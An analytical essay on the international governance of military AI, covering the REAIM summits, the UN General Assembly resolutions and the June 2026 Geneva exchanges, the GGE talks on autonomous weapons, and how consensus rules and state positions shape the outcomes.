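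In the strategy memorandum, the term "responsible AI" appears only in a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The text below rejects models with ideological "tuning" and requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Vestner and Cleobury read this phrase as the only limit the strategy places on the use of AI, and a rather unspecific one. However, the phrase is a contract term that stops suppliers from forbidding lawful military uses. The department's own rules remain in place for now, but officials must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

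The third event was the February summit in A Coruña, where the United States declined to endorse the Pathways (Geopolitechs, *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*).

In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States argues that the 2025 resolution could lead to a global regime with central control over a critical technology and over American forces. It also argues that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The United States points out that its military was the first to publish a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI, so it sees no need for the UN to set the standard. Its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) adds that reliable AI can reduce unintentional harm by giving commanders a better picture of the battlefield.

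The resolution created only three days of informal talks, so the objection is about what might follow them. That worry has some basis, because Vestner and Cleobury themselves thought the talks were meant to prepare for a permanent UN working group. But such a group would still fall far short of controlling any country's armed forces. More importantly, the argument does not explain why the United States suspended the Declaration, which was non-binding, written in Washington and entirely outside the UN. In the same explanation of vote, the United States even welcomes work with other nations outside the UN. The strategy's emphasis on speed may explain the suspension better, though neither document gives a reason for it.

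Vestner and Cleobury call the American change a "paradigm shift" for the summits. Besides the setback to any norm cascade, they point out that much of the world's AI technology comes from the United States. They also cite the new National Defense Strategy, which dismisses the "rules-based international order" as an abstraction. The term "paradigm shift" fits American diplomacy, but it is less certain how much has changed inside the armed forces. The Biden administration also wanted to adopt AI quickly and opposed a treaty on LAWS, and the current administration still claims to set the "gold standard" for responsible use.

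### Can the summits take over the practical work?

Vestner and Cleobury argued before the A Coruña summit that the summits could fill the gap on operational questions by helping states and others share knowledge and practices. Unlike the Declaration process, the summits include companies and researchers, allow states that have not endorsed anything to attend, and have detailed guidance in the Global Commission's report. The Pathways show that participants can agree on a practical text without American leadership.

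The summits do not give states a way to work through implementation together. The Declaration brought together governments that had all promised to implement the same measures, and gave them working groups to compare how they did it. The summits' closed sessions are ministerial meetings held many months apart, and they include states that have promised nothing. A defence ministry may be reluctant to describe a failed test in that setting. The Pathways did not create a permanent dialogue either, and they have 45 endorsers, compared with the Declaration's 58.

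So far, the summits have been a better substitute for the Declaration's guidance than for its meetings. The fourth summit, in April 2027, at least gives states another occasion to meet. Vestner and Cleobury observed in Just Security in July 2026 that the United States, which had stayed away from the UN talks that June, had not rejected the summits the way it had rejected a UN role.

The other endorsers of the Declaration promised to continue discussions among themselves, and nothing in the text requires the United States to convene them. Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal, which were to help chair the working groups, could call the next meeting, perhaps alongside the summit in Nairobi.

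## What place do the summits keep beside the United Nations?

Since 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea have addressed military AI through both the summits and a series of UN General Assembly resolutions. The summits still bring defence ministers, companies and researchers together, and let willing states agree on a text without waiting for the rest. But the summits cannot make law, and UN bodies have begun to invite industry as well.

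### Three forums with different rules

| Forum | Subject | Who takes part | How states decide | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits | All military AI | Invited governments, companies, researchers and campaigners | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Non-binding documents |
| General Assembly, through its First Committee | Any security question | All UN member states | By vote | Resolutions, political commitments and treaties |
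| GGE | LAWS only | Members of the weapons convention | By consensus | Proposals that the convention's members could turn into a protocol |

A treaty that the Assembly adopts binds only the states that join it, so a majority can vote for rules without the United States or Russia but cannot impose those rules on them. The GGE can agree on a text only if the military powers accept it. Their acceptance gives the text more weight, but any one of them can block agreement.

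The summits admit companies but not all governments. The hosts have never invited Russia, at first because of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Vestner and Cleobury wrote in Just Security in September 2024 that people still saw the summits as mainly Western, and they counted Russia's absence among the limits of the process. By February 2026 they were explaining the shift to the General Assembly as a response to such criticism.

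### How the subject reached the General Assembly

Before the Seoul summit, Vestner and Cleobury, who had talked to diplomats and organisers, reported that its co-hosts would bring a resolution on military AI to the General Assembly that October. They expected it to ask states for their views and the Secretary-General for a report, and they did not expect it to replace the summits, at least at first. Resolution 79/239 made both requests and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the first time.

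In the report, published in the summer of 2025, the Secretary-General recommended "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The sponsors took a smaller step with their second text, resolution 80/58, which the Assembly adopted in December 2025. It provided for one three-day meeting of "informal exchanges" in Geneva. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, states were to discuss the report, existing and emerging proposals for norms, and next steps. UNODA would then write a factual summary for the First Committee. The resolution also opened the meeting to the "full participation" of the Red Cross, academia, civil society and industry. This made the range of participants similar to a summit's, but governments did not need an invitation.

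Vestner and Cleobury wrote in Just Security that the meeting seemed to prepare the way for an open-ended working group, which every UN member state may join, though it was not itself a new formal process. Austria's experience with LAWS gave some reason for caution about that prospect. In 2023 Austria had taken LAWS to the Assembly in much the same way, with a resolution asking for states' views and a report. The Secretary-General's 2024 report repeated his call for a binding instrument by 2026, but the two resolutions that followed only arranged two days of consultations in New York and called on the GGE to complete its mandate by the end of 2026.

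### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first UN meeting devoted to military AI as a whole. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that governments and non-governmental organisations heard experts describe how armed forces use AI to find targets and recommend courses of action to commanders. The Maven Smart System, for example, helped US forces identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026.

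Many participants worried that such systems speed up decisions and leave people less time to judge them, which could lead to unintended escalation and more civilian deaths. They also feared that armed forces would comply less well with the law of armed conflict. Most of the discussion was about conventional operations, but numerous participants insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, a subject missing from the Pathways.

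The proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on using AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants did not agree on any of these measures, though they largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to work out next steps for the Assembly to discuss in the autumn.

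The three largest military powers took quite different positions:

- The United States stayed away. It had voted against the resolution that created the meeting, because it feared a global regime over its technology and its forces.
- Russia took part, although it had voted against the same resolution, and firmly opposed binding measures. In July, Vestner and Cleobury wrote in Just Security that Russia considers the summits "destructive" and wants states to decide on military AI by consensus.
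- China supports a UN process. In February Vestner and Cleobury thought it unlikely that China would take over the leading American role at the summits.

Unlike the summits, the UN allows Russia to attend and lets China support international work on military AI without endorsing a text that Western governments largely shaped. The United States' position is harder to explain, because it took part in all three summits and then missed the UN meeting.

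### The case for a single working group

By the summer of 2026, diplomacy on military AI included the summits and their regional consultations, the GGE, the Assembly's separate discussions of LAWS and of military AI, and a resolution that Mexico had introduced in 2025 on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. Vestner and Cleobury argued in Just Security that there were too many overlapping forums. They preferred an open-ended working group with a narrow task, and suggested that it could decide by consensus, which might bring in the United States and Russia.

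Their view had changed somewhat. In September 2024 they had written that no comprehensive process could deal with all the complex issues of military AI, and that parallel initiatives would continue. The two positions are compatible if the working group's task is narrow, since the group then doesn't have to be comprehensive. But it would leave many questions to other forums, and the overlap would shrink less than the argument for a single process implies.

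Overlap may also have advantages. In their chapter on 2025 for the SIPRI yearbook, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin see AI's appearance on so many agendas as recognition that a many-sided problem needs a many-sided response. Decision-support software, autonomous weapons and nuclear early warning raise different questions, and a state that blocks progress on one in one forum cannot block all of them everywhere. The overlap mainly burdens small foreign ministries, which may have one official for the whole field and would probably benefit from a single UN process.

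The number of forums has grown since the article appeared. In October 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, announced a forum on military AI for "actors from every relevant sector" (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). The forum is part of a centre on AI, peace and security that UNIDIR had set up that summer. ABC News calls it the first international forum for the key players, which overlooks the REAIM summits. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. He was more specific about the centre's work on practical, voluntary guidelines for companies, on which UNIDIR was consulting defence firms, software developers and investors.

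This is very close to the work with industry that the Pathways had left to future summit hosts. UNIDIR also has an advantage that the summits have lost, because all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, have contributed money to the centre, according to Geiss. The contributions indicate that neither government objects to every UN activity on military AI, though funding a research centre is a long way from accepting rules.

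### The decisions of October and November

Vestner and Cleobury also identified a problem of timing. The First Committee would decide in October what to do about military AI in general, but the members of the weapons convention would not settle the future of the talks on LAWS until their Review Conference in November. Vestner and Cleobury had argued in February that if the convention gave the GGE a full mandate to negotiate a treaty, there would be no need to take LAWS to the General Assembly. If it did not, many states would demand treaty talks there and would be unlikely to accept a second formal process on military AI alongside them. The states would then have to merge the two subjects or let the broader one wait. In October, the sponsors could not know which situation they would face.

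The First Committee adopted the third resolution on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, Nguyen (2026) writes in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* on the South Korean government's website. The name suggests more than another informal exchange but less than the open-ended working group that Vestner and Cleobury had recommended. A looser format would have been sensible just over two weeks before the Review Conference, since it keeps the subject on the UN's agenda without competing with possible treaty talks on LAWS, but it is uncertain whether the sponsors reasoned this way. The vote shows much broader support at the UN than at the summits, since only 35 states signed the Pathways in A Coruña. However, voting for more dialogue is easier for a government than endorsing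 a list of things its armed forces should do.

The GGE had meanwhile produced its most substantial result in years. Its mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument on LAWS, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. France and Germany had come to favour a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the others. As of September 2024, Japan, India, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States still opposed any new binding instrument. South Korea was thus promoting responsible AI while resisting a treaty. In early September 2026, under a Dutch chair, the convention's 128 members reached consensus on a non-binding text that could lead to future rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026).

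The Review Conference then met from 16 November until after four in the morning on 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. States instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports, but left open whether it would be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

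Reactions depended on what people had hoped for. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could also see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". A diplomat who was in the room said that the military powers had put up many obstacles, but that a protocol was still possible and the deadline was short.

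The outcome falls between the two cases that Vestner and Cleobury considered in February. The GGE's successor talks have a task and a deadline but no promise of a treaty. Campaigners could turn to the General Assembly, where 163 states have backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But governments that want a treaty have a reason to wait until 2028, because a protocol that includes the military powers would be worth more than one without them. If they wait, the Assembly will have more room for the broader subject of military AI, and the structured dialogue could become the working group that Vestner and Cleobury wanted.

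### Would a veto help?

Some evidence suggests that consensus rules could bring in the United States and Russia. Both take part in the talks under the weapons convention, where they have a veto. The United States missed the June exchanges, where it had no veto, although that meeting was not supposed to decide anything. A veto would also answer part of the American objection, because Washington could block any global regime, but the United States also objects to the UN deciding the future of AI at all.

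It is less clear that Russia needs a veto to attend, since it came to Geneva in June without one. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, as Aleshin (2026) reports for Russian state media in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*. The resolution is about developing countries' access to the technology, not about weapons. But the vote shows that Russia accepts majority decisions on AI when it has the majority, so its wish for consensus on military AI probably has more to do with the veto than with principle.

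The GGE shows how the veto hinders negotiations. Vestner and Cleobury described its progress as incremental, and in February they gave the absence of a consensus rule as one reason for moving talks to the General Assembly. The events of autumn 2026 are further evidence. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats changed the September text in the last 15 hours of negotiation, removing wording that required AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. The anonymous account deserves some caution, but it fits both governments' public positions. If it is accurate, the two countries removed a requirement that resembles the Pentagon's own 2020 principle of reliability.

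The veto did not prevent all agreement, however. The United States opposed binding rules but accepted a two-year mandate that leaves the legal question open. A consensus body can evidently make progress when around 100 states press for more and the holdouts don't want to be blamed for a collapse.

Whether a veto is acceptable therefore depends on the task. If a working group only had to organise exchanges about testing, legal reviews or incident reporting, a weak common text would do little harm, and having the largest military powers present would be valuable. If it had to set limits on what armed forces may do, a veto would let the states with the most to limit control what those limits were. Vestner and Cleobury's two suggestions, a narrow task and consensus, therefore work well together, but they would fit badly with the demands of states that want the UN to regulate military AI by treaty.

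### What Nairobi could add

Kenya's summit in April 2027 will be the first since the UN track began in earnest. In February 2026, Vestner and Cleobury set out two possible roles for future summits. The more modest is an annual occasion for governments, companies and researchers to compare developments. The more ambitious is a permanent, year-round dialogue, free of UN formality, that would enable the annual summits to establish global norms. UNIDIR's new centre, which already has an office and staff, competes for that second role. Working with the centre may be easier for the summits than building a rival, especially since UNIDIR facilitated their regional consultations in 2025.

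The summits' strongest remaining advantage may be who attends them. Before the Seoul summit, Vestner and Cleobury expected about 40 ministers and deputy ministers, with more defence than foreign ministers. Diplomats usually speak for their countries at the UN, but defence ministries buy the systems, train the operators and write the procedures. A text such as the Pathways, with its testing requirements and audit trails, is mostly addressed to those ministries.

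Holding a summit in Africa could matter too. Most endorsers of the Pathways are European, and the location gives the organisers their best chance yet to change the impression that the summits are a Western project. The organisers will also have to decide again whether to invite Russia, which now discusses the same subject with them at the UN.
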